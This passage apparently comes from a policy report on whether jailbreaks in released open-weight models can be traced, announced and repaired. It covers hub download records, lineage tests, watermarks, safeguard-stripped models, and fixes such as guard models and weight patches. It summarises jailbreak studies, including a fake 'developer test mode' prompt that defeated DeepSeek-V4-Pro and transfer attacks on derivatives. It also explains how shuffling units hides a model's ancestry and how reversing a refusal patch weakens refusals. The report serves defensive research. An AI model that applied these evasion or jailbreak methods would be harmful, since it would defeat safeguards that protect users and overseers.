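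A better reply is that most serious crimes need something besides a model. A person who wants to release a pathogen has to obtain or make it, and a fraudster has to move the money. Police, banks and DNA suppliers can act at those points against anyone, including people using closed models or no AI. Criminal law applies to private individuals even where the AI Act does not.

This reply fails when the computer produces the harm directly, as with synthetic images of child sexual abuse, because there is no supplier to refuse an order. An EU ban on AI systems that generate such material takes effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission. The ban lets authorities act against companies that offer these tools, but finding someone who makes the images at home still depends on ordinary police work.

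The case for relying on defences at the point of harm is weaker when an open-weight model is far more capable than earlier ones, because defences take time to build. A software company may need months to repair flaws that a new model can find in an afternoon. Governments that take this approach would therefore need working defences before such a model's weights are released.

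## Whether holders of copies can be reached and would act

A business with a copy of a model can contain a jailbreak only if it hears about the problem and acts. Recalls, notices and monitoring all depend on this. A developer of open weights rarely knows who has copies of its model, and most of the available records belong to the hub that hosts it.

### What a hub records

Hugging Face's download totals don't show how many people have downloaded a model, because the site counts file requests. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site adds a download whenever a computer requests a particular file, usually a small settings file, even if the request only checks the file's details. A program that makes this check every time it starts can add dozens of downloads a month from one machine, but a company that downloads a model once and copies it to 500 machines adds only one.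 The three million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b could therefore come from a very large or a fairly small number of deployers.

Hugging Face receives the IP addresses of downloaders. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, it counts all dataset requests from one address within five minutes as a single download. But an address often belongs to a cloud company or a whole office, and it doesn't tell a developer whom to contact.

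Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a paid feature that shows an organisation the total downloads for each of its models, but not who downloaded them. Companies that download models can consult Hugging Face's *Download Analytics*, which reports how much data each member of staff downloaded and when they last did so, but not which models or versions. An administrator at a clinic who read a safety notice could not use this report to find out whether a colleague had downloaded the affected model.

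Gated models are the main exception. Hugging Face's *Gated models* says that a publisher can require people to share a username and email address before they get the files. Applicants for Meta's Llama models fill in their details, accept the licence and wait up to a few days for approval, according to Meta's *Hugging Face*. This gives the publisher the closest equivalent in open weights to a device maker's customer list. However, Hugging Face grants access only to individuals, not organisations, so an address may stop working when an engineer changes jobs. Anyone with the files can also pass them on to people who never applied.

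A hub can also display warnings. If a publisher names a newer version on an old model's card, Hugging Face puts a banner on the old page with a link to the update. That helps people who visit the page, but a program that downloads the model automatically doesn't display the banner. Replacing the files would reach some of those programs, but careful companies often set their programs to load one exact version. This protects them from a tampered update but also keeps a flawed model in use.

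No hub has a record of copies on private machines, derivatives that nobody published, or files on other sites. In one case from November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face and found five that carried a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the computer. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people had downloaded them 2,428 times. Hugging Face disabled the files, but a copy of one was still available from Ollama, a popular program for running models locally that has its own online library.

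### Inferring a model's ancestry from its weights

Before anyone can warn the users of a derivative, someone has to know which model it derives from. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, note that Hugging Face's field for naming a parent model is optional and unverified. They cite a study in which more than 60% of models on the site named no parent. Derivatives also make up a substantial share of the site's downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) puts the share for fine-tuned models at 21%, with another 16% for models that had further general training and 4% for compressed ones.

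The weights themselves can reveal a missing parent, because fine-tuning usually moves each parameter only slightly. An investigator can take the numbers at the same positions in two models, treat them as two long vectors *a* and *b*, and calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Copies and light modifications of a model score close to 1 against the original, and models trained separately score close to 0. In Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, a compressed copy of the language model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines this measure with three others. It reads only a sample of the weights, so it can check a typical 15-gigabyte model in about two minutes. In a test with eight candidate parents, it identified the right one for all 13 derivatives and had no false matches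 in 107 comparisons with unrelated models.

That is a strong result, but the test was small. Zero errors in 107 comparisons is compatible with a true error rate of almost 3%. Even at a tenth of that rate, a developer searching millions of models would get many false matches, so it would need to confirm each one before listing the model.

Somebody who wants to hide a model's origin can also defeat the simple comparison by shuffling the order of its internal units. The model behaves exactly as before, but the numbers no longer line up with those of its parent. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, get around this by multiplying the matrices on either side of the shuffled units. If *P* is the matrix that does the shuffling, it cancels out:

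(W_out Pᵀ)(P W_in) = W_out W_in

The method then subtracts a pattern that all trained models of this design share and compares what is left. It separated derivatives from independent models without error in tests on small networks. It also correctly sorted ten public models into three relatives of LLaMA-2 and seven unrelated models with a similar design. It requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width, and it shows only that they are related, not which came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) offers a way to work out the order, using the fact that a fine-tuned model fits its own training examples unusually well and models made from it inherit some of that fit.

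Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an old one's answers. The new model shares no weights with the old one but may well inherit some of its weaknesses. Changing the number of layers also defeats modelDNA, which found no match for a model extended from 32 layers to 48.

Vision-language models complicate the search because most are built from at least two models, a language model and an image encoder. A class of jailbreaks that exploits the encoder may affect models with unrelated language models, so a useful record of a model's lineage would have to include both. Undeclared copying happens with these models too. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that in June 2024, people outside the project showed that Llama3-V was largely a copy of another vision-language model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. A notice that listed only declared derivatives of MiniCPM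 would have omitted Llama3-V.

An ancestry test identifies files, not who holds them, and a developer can't scan a private derivative, though its holder can. For example, a clinic with a poorly documented model could run the test on its own machine to learn whether the model descends from one named in a notice, which a file hash would not show.

### Watermarks in a model's answers

A developer could also look for its model in other companies' products by testing their answers for a watermark, a faint statistical pattern in word choice that readers don't notice but a detector can find. The developer would need to train the pattern into the weights before release. It could then question a shop's chatbot, for example, and if the replies contain the watermark, infer that the shop runs its model.

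The pattern weakens as people modify the model. *MarkTune* (2025) reports how often a detector recognised watermarked text when the researchers allowed it to be wrong about 1% of other text:

| Change to the model | Watermarked text detected |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Pruning (removing some of the weights) | 84% |
| Compression to 8-bit numbers | 75% |
| Merging with another model | 58% |

Fine-tuning can do more damage. With a different watermark and a looser 5% error rate, *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports detection rates of 70% after 300 steps of training on mathematics and 37% after 1,500. Competing methods did worse. Researchers have made some progress with merging. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) describes a watermark that fine-tuning weakens but that partly recovers when the fine-tuned model is merged.

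Even a good detector produces many false leads when few products use the model. Suppose a developer tests one reply from each of 100,000 assistants, of which 1,000 run its model unaltered. At *MarkTune*'s rates, it would correctly identify 964 and wrongly identify 990 others. Testing more text from each assistant would help, but some products, such as a payslip reader that returns a name and a monthly income, have almost no choice of words in which to embed a watermark. Watermarks also can't identify models already released without them, so at best they could help find some public services that run future models.

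### What happened to 16,977 flagged models

The best evidence on whether users respond to warnings concerns a different kind of flaw. For *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code, software packages, derivative models and web applications for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security company's scanner had flagged as unsafe.

Most of the flags that the study examined closely concerned files in an old format that can run hidden code as soon as someone loads the model. Others cover backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it receives a secret trigger, and unsafe operations that start while the model runs. The flags do not cover jailbreaks.

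| Where the flagged models turned up | Flagged models found there | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub, a site for sharing software | 3,757 | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories (project folders) |
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 | 419 derivatives, with 22,963 downloads |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

A flaw in even a small model can spread widely. One model that classifies the sentiment of text had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories and 82 hosted applications. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 derivatives. Only four of the 24 had moved to a safer file format that can't run hidden code, although the format was freely available.

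Nguyen and colleagues also studied how programmers load flagged models, using 1,156 files of code. None of the recurring patterns they found included a check of where the model came from or whether its files were intact. In 554 places the code loaded a model in a way that could matter for its flaw, and in 553 of these the safeguard was missing, switched off or unavailable. Programmers who use ordinary software packages get automatic alerts when a package has a known flaw. The researchers found no equivalent for models, and they recommend that the download tool show a warning when someone requests a flagged one.

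The study found 22% of the flagged models in code. Many of the others may never have had any users, so their absence does not show that people heeded the warning. The study took a single snapshot and did not ask programmers whether they had seen a flag. Code that names a model may also never run, and the model with the most references exists only for testing software. However, the search missed private code and other hubs, so the researchers think the true exposure is probably higher.

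Some programmers may have had reason to ignore the earlier flags. The November scan of the whole site found only five models with a planted trojan, which suggests that many of those flags marked a risky format rather than an actual attack, although the two scans used different criteria. People learn to ignore flags that usually turn out to be harmless. They might well respond better to a developer's own notice with test results and a specific instruction.

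Even so, the study supports a fairly pessimistic conclusion about jailbreaks. The flaws it examined remained in thousands of projects, although they were easier to deal with in almost every respect, because a scanner could find them in the file, the warning was public, and the remedy was often a different format or a single setting. A jailbreak class has no comparably simple test or fix, so a warning that stays on a model's page is unlikely to do better. The main obstacle seems to be that the warning and the code that loads the model are in different places, and a hub or the makers of loading software could change that.

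### How common safeguard removal is

Reaching misusers, by contrast, achieves nothing. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI tested 21 leading open-weight language models and found that people could modify every one to bypass its safeguards. Saad Hossain, who led the study, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that current defences don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a released model stays safe. The team published its test suite, TamperBench, so that others can measure new defences in the same way.

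Many people don't have to modify a model themselves because they can download one that someone else has modified. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. A wider search by the security company 10a Labs, described in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), found 3,471 original models of this kind published between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 for each original. These totals are approximate because an AI model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy. After an automated tool appeared in late 2025, the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

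The compressed copies matter most for any attempt at removal because they run on ordinary computers and remain available when the original disappears. Three accounts made 52% of them, so a hub could in principle reduce the supply by acting against only a few accounts. But one of the three has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, so closing it would mostly affect ordinary users. Another, which made 936 of the copies, has already gone from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says that further copies of its models are still in circulation.

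Some people use stripped models for legitimate purposes. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub built to work with such models and classed 25% as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. About 16% of the applications process documents, and someone running one may dislike refusals but still not want instructions hidden in a stranger's scanned letter to take control of the program. These users would have good reason to read a notice about instructions hidden in images. Many would not see it on Hugging Face, however, since 43% of the applications mention Ollama in their instructions and only 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face.

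These figures show that someone who wants to misuse a model has thousands of alternatives to a newly discovered jailbreak, and that releasing a corrected model would not remove any of them. The figures do not measure how many people use stripped models to cause harm.

### Hugging Face's policy and Nvidia's purchase

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's safeguards may not break this rule, because a model can be made to answer everything without being designed for attacks. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

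In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. It left up the same uploader's other stripped models, including one based on GLM-5.3 and one described as an unrestricted Kimi K3.1. It also left up models that other accounts openly advertised for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only that one. If it removed the model because of its name, uploaders can comply by choosing a less explicit name.

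Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 developed working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In the same article, Stokel-Walker reports that a version without safeguards complied with every request in a separate set of harmful ones. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he sees offering the modified model to everybody as different. He is probably right about people with little skill, because a ready-made model saves them work. Consistently taking such models down would deter some of them, even though existing copies would remain.

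Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has bought Hugging Face, which Stokel-Walker thinks makes the inconsistency more of a problem. The most important hub now belongs to a company that regulators can easily find and that has a lot to lose. Nvidia could also pay for better scanning and alerts. But its commercial interests are mixed, because it sells the chips that open-weight models run on and gains when more people run them. It is therefore uncertain what a hub owner will do voluntarily, though a legal duty would work much better on a hub owner than on millions of anonymous holders.

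### Estimating how many deployers a notice protects

A rough calculation shows how quickly protection shrinks between a notice and its effect. Leave misusers out and suppose that somebody can identify 60% of a model's good-faith deployers, that half of those read the notice, and that 40% of the readers act on it:

Share protected = identifiable × read × act = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12%

All three figures are invented, but they are not obviously too pessimistic. Only about a quarter of Abbott's heart devices had the security update after two years, even though conditions were much better. The second and third figures are shares of the people remaining after the previous step.

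Three measures could raise the result, each mainly through a different factor. A subscriber register, where deployers leave an address when they download a model, makes more of them identifiable. A hub alert, shown during the download or sent to account holders, gets more of them to read the warning. An automatic version check in the software that runs the model compares it with a published list of flawed versions at every start. This check mainly raises the share who act, because it can turn off image input until somebody decides what to do. The improved figures below are invented too.

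| Measure | Identifiable | Read | Act | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice alone | 60% | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| With a register | 90% | 50% | 40% | 18% |
| With a hub alert | 60% | 80% | 40% | 19% |
| With a version check | 60% | 50% | 80% | 24% |
| With all three | 90% | 80% | 80% | 58% |

Because the factors multiply, raising the lowest one can increase the total most. Tracing copies to identify every deployer would raise the total only to 20%, whereas getting every reader to act would raise it to 30%.

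The table probably understates the value of the version check, which works without anyone identifying the deployer or getting them to open an email. If 70% of deployers used software with the check and 80% of those accepted its advice, it would protect 56% of deployers by itself. The software could download the whole list and compare versions locally, so nobody would learn which model the deployer runs. The check would still miss computers without an internet connection, and misusers would switch it off. It would also miss derivatives unless the list included their hashes or the software could test ancestry.

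Counting deployers equally may also give the wrong impression, because some serve far more people than others. Suppose ten hosting companies handle 70% of all requests to a model and all ten act on a notice, while only 12% of the remaining use gets any protection. The share of requests protected is then:

0.70 + 0.30 × 0.12 ≈ 74%

Several hosting companies were running Kimi K3 on the day of its release, so a developer can find at least some of the largest deployers without a register. But contacting those companies would not help clinics that run their own copies, often because their data is sensitive.

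### Data that would settle the question

Researchers could replace most of the invented figures within a year. The cheapest step would be to repeat Nguyen and colleagues' search of public code before a notice and again one, three and six months after it. The number of projects that drop or update the model would give a first measure of how many holders act, at least among those who publish their code.

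Hugging Face could run an experiment to measure how warnings affect downloads of flawed models. When a developer announces a flaw, the hub could show a warning in the download tool to a random half of the accounts that request the old version, then compare how many in each half are still requesting it 90 days later. Developers of gated models could write to everyone on their lists and telephone a random sample, much as device makers check on a recall, to learn how many addresses still work, how many people read the message and what they did about it.

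Weighting the results by use would require hosting companies to publish how many requests they handle for each model version before and after a notice. The makers of programs such as Ollama could ask users for permission to collect the same counts from private machines. Users who agree are probably more cooperative than average, so their counts would give an upper limit on how well private deployers respond.

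People who misuse models will not answer surveys or agree to share their counts. Police records would be the most useful substitute, if investigators noted whether the models on suspects' computers still had their safeguards. If nearly all had lost them, a new jailbreak would matter very little to this group. If many still had them, jailbreaks and fixing them in later releases would matter more for misuse than the ease of removing safeguards suggests.

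## Whether a flaw in released weights can be repaired

A deployer who reads a safety notice and wants to act on it still needs something to install. For a vision-language model, there are four kinds of remedy:

| Remedy | What the deployer does | Main cost | Use on a derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint (a retrained version of the weights) | Replaces the old model | Repeating any fine-tuning and testing the product again | None until someone repeats the fine-tuning |
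| Add-on parameters | Loads a small extra file with the existing weights | Testing, and usually more wrongful refusals | Possible if the derivative has the same structure |
| Guard model | Runs a second model that screens images and text | Extra hardware, delay and blocked harmless uploads | Works with any model |
| Change to the software that runs the model | Updates or reconfigures the program | Usually small, but may remove a useful feature | Works with most models |

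Whoever runs the model can switch off all four remedies. When a shop runs the model as an assistant, its customers can't switch them off, so any of the four could protect the assistant from a doctored photograph.

### A new checkpoint with more safety training

To retrain a model against a class of jailbreaks, the developer collects images from the class, pairs them with refusals, and trains the model until it refuses similar images. Training on more typed examples would probably not be enough. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that refusals in ten vision-language models depended mainly on text. Five refused more than 90% of typed harmful requests, whatever picture came with them. When the picture was harmful and the typed question was innocent, nine of the ten refused less than 26% of the time. Some of their answers may have been acceptable, since describing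 a disturbing photograph doesn't always help someone do harm.

A model trained only on refusals may start to refuse requests about ordinary photographs. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore includes harmless requests that the model should answer in its training data, about 2,500 for Qwen3-VL. Some models answer by giving a position in the picture, a format that doesn't allow a written refusal, so the paper's training examples pair the refusal with placeholder coordinates.

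*Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well safety training on images holds up. The researchers computed images that jailbroke two sizes of Qwen2-VL, then tried them on copies that had received further safety training on 3,927 examples. Some were ordinary optimised images, while others were designed to keep working after small changes to the model and were combined with a text prompt. The table shows success rates on 520 harmful requests for copies whose training could change every part of the model.

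| Attack | 2B model, before | 2B model, after | 7B model, before | 7B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimised image | 94.8% | 0% | 98.8% | 0% |
| Image designed to survive changes, with text | 99.7% | 96.4% | 99.7% | 86.5% |

A developer that tested only the ordinary images would have announced a complete repair. Even the 0% is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers had computed those images on the old weights. If the developer published the retrained model, an attacker could download it and compute new images. The study counted an attack as successful if the model gave a set opening phrase and no refusal wording, so the high success rates don't show how useful the answers were.

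### Add-on parameters

An add-on is a small extra file that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original weights, so the deployer can remove it if it causes problems. The smallest kind is a learned prefix, a short run of vectors that the software puts in front of every request. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a prefix that adds 0.003% to a model's parameters. LoRA, a common type of add-on, adds about 200 times as many parameters and reduces risk somewhat more.

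Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested a different add-on on text models that other people had fine-tuned and published. As a language model processes a request, each of its layers produces a vector. The researchers recorded these vectors in the original model for harmful and harmless requests, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *v* associated with refusing. For a weight matrix *W* in that layer, the patch adds:

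ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

This multiplies the part of the matrix's output that lies along *v* by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. With λ = 0.2, the setting for the smaller models, that part becomes 20% larger. Finding the directions took a minute or two on one processor, and the same patch was then used for every derivative of that original model.

The gains were modest. The wrongful refusals in this table are refusals of harmless requests. Many of these requests were chosen because they look harmful, so the rates are much higher than in normal use.

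| Model family | Models patched | Attack success rate | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 49% → 41% | 70% → 72% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 35% → 32% | 74% → 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 34% → 33% | 69% → 73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 47% → 42% | 59% → 67% |

For the largest models, the patch added more wrongful refusals than it removed successful attacks. The averages also hide that three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B models got worse overall on a score that combined resistance to misuse, help with cyberattacks, wrongful refusals and general ability. Small differences are unreliable because the three AI models that graded the answers all agreed on only 22% of them. The tests did not include attackers who adapted to the patch. Han and Takahashi also warn that someone who reverses the patch's sign can use it to weaken refusals, so publishing it gives misusers another tool, though they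 already have many.

Some evidence suggests that this approach could extend to images. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), a refusal direction learned from text alone also made vision-language models refuse harmful images more often. Without a correction, it pushed the models towards refusing safe images too, and at high strength it made Gemma 3 less safe. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites evidence that such directions generalise unreliably and that refusal involves more than one of them. A developer would therefore need to test a patch derived from text on the actual image jailbreak before releasing it.

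### Guard models for images and text

A guard model leaves the vulnerable model unchanged, so a deployer can use the same guard with an original model, a derivative or a replacement. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter guard for images and text that runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. The weights are free under the Apache 2.0 licence. A company still running Pixtral 12B could put Shieldstral in front of that model, although Mistral does not present it as a remedy for Pixtral.

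The deployer writes a rule as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this image contain instructions addressed to an AI system?" Shieldstral reads the question along with the image, any accompanying text, or both. It then compares the raw scores *z* that it gives to the words "yes" and "no":

score = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

The guard gives each upload a score between 0 and 1, and the deployer sets the score at which the software blocks it. Because each rule is just a sentence, a clinic could add one on the day it received a notice, but it would still have to check that the guard applied the new rule well. A guard trained mainly to recognise violence or abuse might miss words such as "approve this refund", which are not harmful content in the usual sense.

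Mistral says Shieldstral matches or beats open guard models up to seven times its size on benchmarks. Those comparisons don't show how it would perform against a new jailbreak class in a particular product, where attacks are usually rare. If a shop receives 10,000 images a day and ten are attacks, a guard that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless images would stop nine attacks and block about 100 harmless images. An employee could review those 109 flagged images, but review would be expensive for a service with millions.

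A guard can also have flaws. Shieldstral is an open-weight model that reads images, so an attacker can download it and look for images that fool it. If a guard misses 10% of attacks and the main model complies with 20%, then 2% get past both, provided the two failures are independent. An attacker who optimises one image against both models could succeed much more often.

### Changes to the software that runs the model

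Some repairs are best made in the software that runs the model, such as turning off prefilling for customers, which takes almost no work. For images, *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a defence that estimates, while the model is running, how far an image shifts the model's internal activity away from refusal, then adjusts the influence of the image's tokens to counteract the shift. This requires access to the model's internals, which a company running its own copy has but a customer of a hosting service normally does not. The defence also takes extra computation, and an attacker who knows about it could look for images that jailbreak the model without causing a measurable shift.

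The easiest change is to add a safety reminder to the system message. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested this against a strong attack on fine-tuned text models, and the reminder lowered the attack's success rate by only 2 to 5 percentage points. A filter for unnatural-looking text made no difference, because the attack prompts read like normal language.

### Whether derivatives inherit jailbreaks

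Derivatives are the hardest models to repair. If a small company has fine-tuned an open-weight model on its own documents, a new checkpoint from the developer doesn't help until the company fine-tunes that version too. To do that, the company needs the original documents, the training settings and someone who knows how to use them. Many people who run a derivative didn't make it and have none of these.

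Tan and colleagues studied whether derivatives share their parent's weaknesses. They took eight open-weight text models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, each already trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned each separately on five datasets covering general instructions, programming and mathematics. Nearly all of the 40 resulting derivatives refused direct harmful requests. The researchers then simulated an attacker who can download the parent but has no access to the derivative, even to query it.

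The attack used the parent model's internal activity to find jailbreaks likely to work on its fine-tuned versions too. A jailbreak counted as a success only if it worked on both the parent and the derivative. Averaged over each parent's five derivatives, the success rate on 100 harmful requests ranged from 62.6% to 89.0%. An older type of attack, built on the parent without using its internal activity, reached only 9% to 40%, so a developer that tested derivatives with the older method would have seriously underestimated how vulnerable they were.

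The attack also still worked after further changes to the derivatives. It succeeded on 54% to 76% of requests after extra training on human preferences, and on 57% to 86% after compression. It usually worked best when built on the derivative's own parent, though attacks built on an unrelated model often succeeded too. The study's main weakness is that the researchers made all the derivatives themselves, with one light round of training in the main tests. The attack still worked when they varied the training settings, but public derivatives that have been merged or trained several times may differ more from their parents.

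Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, offer an explanation for this inheritance. They tested 20 open-weight text models with 10,329 attack prompts, and also measured how similarly each pair of models represents harmless prompts. For each of 10,000 such prompts, they found the 100 others that a model represents most similarly. They then compared the resulting links in models A and B:

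similarity = (links found in both models) / (links found in either model)

Strong jailbreaks transferred well between every pair of models with high similarity. Some pairs with low similarity also shared jailbreaks, so a low score does not guarantee safety. When the researchers trained one model to imitate another's harmless answers, the two became more similar, and jailbreaks written for the imitator worked better on the original. This suggests that similarity helps cause transfer. A developer could use the similarity measure, which requires no harmful prompts, to decide which derivatives to test first.

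Both studies used only text. The closest evidence for images is the Qwen2-VL experiment by Wang and colleagues, who also varied which parts of the model they retrained. When they retrained only the language model in the 7B version, ordinary optimised images still succeeded 41% to 71% of the time. Retraining the image encoder as well reduced this to zero. People who fine-tune a vision-language model cheaply often leave its encoder unchanged, so their derivatives probably remain vulnerable to more image attacks than a thoroughly retrained model would.

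A derivative can also be less safe than its parent without anyone attacking it. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the language part of Qwen2-VL 7B on general-purpose data, the share of openly harmful requests it did not refuse rose from 0.4% to 45%. Fixing the parent's vulnerability to a jailbreak would not restore those refusals.

### A defence that scrambles the parent

Tan and colleagues tested several existing defences on models derived from four parent models. Without a defence, their attack succeeded 67% to 89% of the time. Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data lowered the success rate to between 52% and 75%, and circuit breaking lowered it to between 52% and 67%. Their own defence, PGP-Guard, lowered it to between 18% and 31%, with no noticeable loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

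A company applies PGP-Guard to the public parent model before fine-tuning it. PGP-Guard secretly reorders some of the model's internal units and rescales pairs of matrices, which changes the internal activity that the attack relies on but leaves the model's answers the same. The company then fine-tunes the scrambled copy. An attacker who has only the public parent doesn't know the scrambling key.

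It is somewhat surprising that this works, since the scrambled model initially behaves exactly like the original and so has the same jailbreaks. The scrambling protects the model only if fine-tuning from the scrambled weights produces a model that behaves differently, and an independent test should check how reliably that happens. When the researchers guessed keys at random, the best of ten attempts succeeded on about 30% of requests on average, and each attempt took about 12 hours on a graphics processor.

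PGP-Guard is a precaution for models that have yet to be fine-tuned and will be kept private. A company that has already fine-tuned a model would have to redo the fine-tuning, and anyone who publishes the resulting weights gives attackers a copy to work on directly.

### Carrying a repair over to derivatives

A developer may be able to help derivatives without access to their training data. It can retrain the original model and publish the difference between the old and new weights, which the holder of a derivative then adds to their own copy:

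new = derivative + s × (repaired parent − original parent)

The number *s* sets the strength of the repair. Suppose one parameter is 0.50 in the original parent, 0.46 in the repaired parent and 0.57 in the derivative. At full strength (*s* = 1), the derivative's new value is 0.53. At half strength (*s* = 0.5), it is 0.55. The repair applies the same calculation to every parameter and requires no training.

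Transferring a repair from a parent model to a derivative relies on each parameter doing roughly the same job in both. *Zero-Shot Quantization via Weight-Space Arithmetic* (2026) proves that fine-tuning two models from the same starting weights almost never shuffles their internal units relative to each other. According to *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026), researchers have used weight differences as "patches" to move skills such as instruction-following between compatible models. Transferring a safety repair this way is riskier because a failure may go unnoticed until someone attacks the model.

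The method will fail, or need extra work, in several situations:

- The derivative has a different structure. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) notes that the addition is defined only when both models have the same set of parameters, so extra layers or a larger vocabulary can rule it out.
- The models started from different weights. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) describes a special method for this case, since ordinary addition assumes a common starting point.
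- Fine-tuning changed the same parameters as the repair. Adding the repair may then damage what the derivative learned, or have too little effect.
- Someone has removed the derivative's safeguards. A repair that strengthens refusals may find little left to strengthen.
- The holder used PGP-Guard. The numbers no longer line up, so the holder must apply the secret key to the repair before adding it.

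Tests on text models show that the result depends heavily on the repair itself. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier method called RESTA, which adds to a model's weights the difference between a safe model and a deliberately corrupted copy, scaled to a chosen strength. The paper applied RESTA to one model that a malicious customer had fine-tuned and another that an honest customer had trained to summarise conversations. Raising the strength increased the first model's share of safe answers from 10.5% to 74.4%, but cut the second model's score from 50.4% to 6.3%. At that strength, the honest customer would remove the repair.

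Li and colleagues got better results by training a repair from the start to work on derivatives of the model. Their method, TRACE, repeatedly fine-tunes the parent a little further on a mixture of harmful and ordinary data. After each step, it adjusts a small patch so that the damaged model refuses harmful requests and still performs ordinary tasks. Patched models gave safe answers to at least 94% of harmful questions in every main test, and their task scores stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched models' scores. The patch remained effective even after much longer harmful fine-tuning.

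TRACE is the most promising evidence that one repair can serve many derivatives. But it assumes a company that fine-tunes models for customers and keeps the weights, so nobody could remove the patch or study it to bypass it. The researchers left adaptive attacks and borderline requests for later work, so it is unclear how many harmless questions a patched model would refuse. RESTA did better in Han and Takahashi's tests on public derivatives, which used one modest strength throughout. In the Llama-3.2-1B family, it cut attack success from 49% to 43% and slightly reduced wrongful refusals.

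Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a repair for an image jailbreak can be transferred from a vision-language model to its derivatives. Such a repair might have to change the image encoder, the projection layer and the language model together. If a derivative differs from the original model in only one of these components, part of the repair could transfer while that difference interferes with the rest. Researchers could test this on Qwen2-VL and a few public derivatives without the developers' cooperation.

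For now, a developer that wants to help people fix derivative models should publish its repair as a small change to the original weights. A successor trained from scratch may be safer, but subtracting the original weights from the successor's would not produce a usable patch.

### An old jailbreak in DeepSeek-V4-Pro

In May 2026, Struppek and colleagues defeated DeepSeek-V4-Pro with an old public jailbreak that originally targeted its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. The jailbreak text falsely describes the model as running in a developer's test mode with no restrictions. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

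DeepSeek almost certainly could have blocked this fixed passage on its own service with an ordinary filter, without retraining the model. The company may not have known about the jailbreak, or may have decided that blocking one passage was pointless when people could reword it. Either way, a lack of incentive explains the failure better than a lack of ability. The model refused every direct request, so an ordinary customer would have seen no problem, and no regulator was checking whether new models still had old flaws.

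The finding is much weaker evidence about whether DeepSeek could have blocked the whole class of attacks. A filter for the test-mode text would not have stopped the false claim of special authority, which worked almost as often. Both attacks rely on claims the model cannot check, so a developer would have to train it to refuse harmful requests whatever the user claims. Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether the company tried that and failed.

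No later open-weight release appears to have withstood both the known attacks of a given class and new ones aimed at the repaired model. gpt-oss-120b came close by resisting generic prefills, but adapted prefills defeated it. Wang and colleagues report that image attacks built on Qwen2-VL transfer poorly to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation. This may only mean that the images fitted the old weights too closely, and the broader attack by Cui and colleagues shows that other kinds of image may still transfer when one kind doesn't.

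Developers have made some progress against prompt injection, a related attack in which someone gives a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes falling success rates, but attackers still succeeded about half the time with ten attempts. The update calls technical protections for open-weight models "immature".

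### Fixing an example and fixing a class

A developer fixes an example when a known attack stops working, and fixes a class when new attacks on the same weakness also fail. To tell them apart, testers need attacks that played no part in making the repair. For writing hidden in images, the test could work like this:

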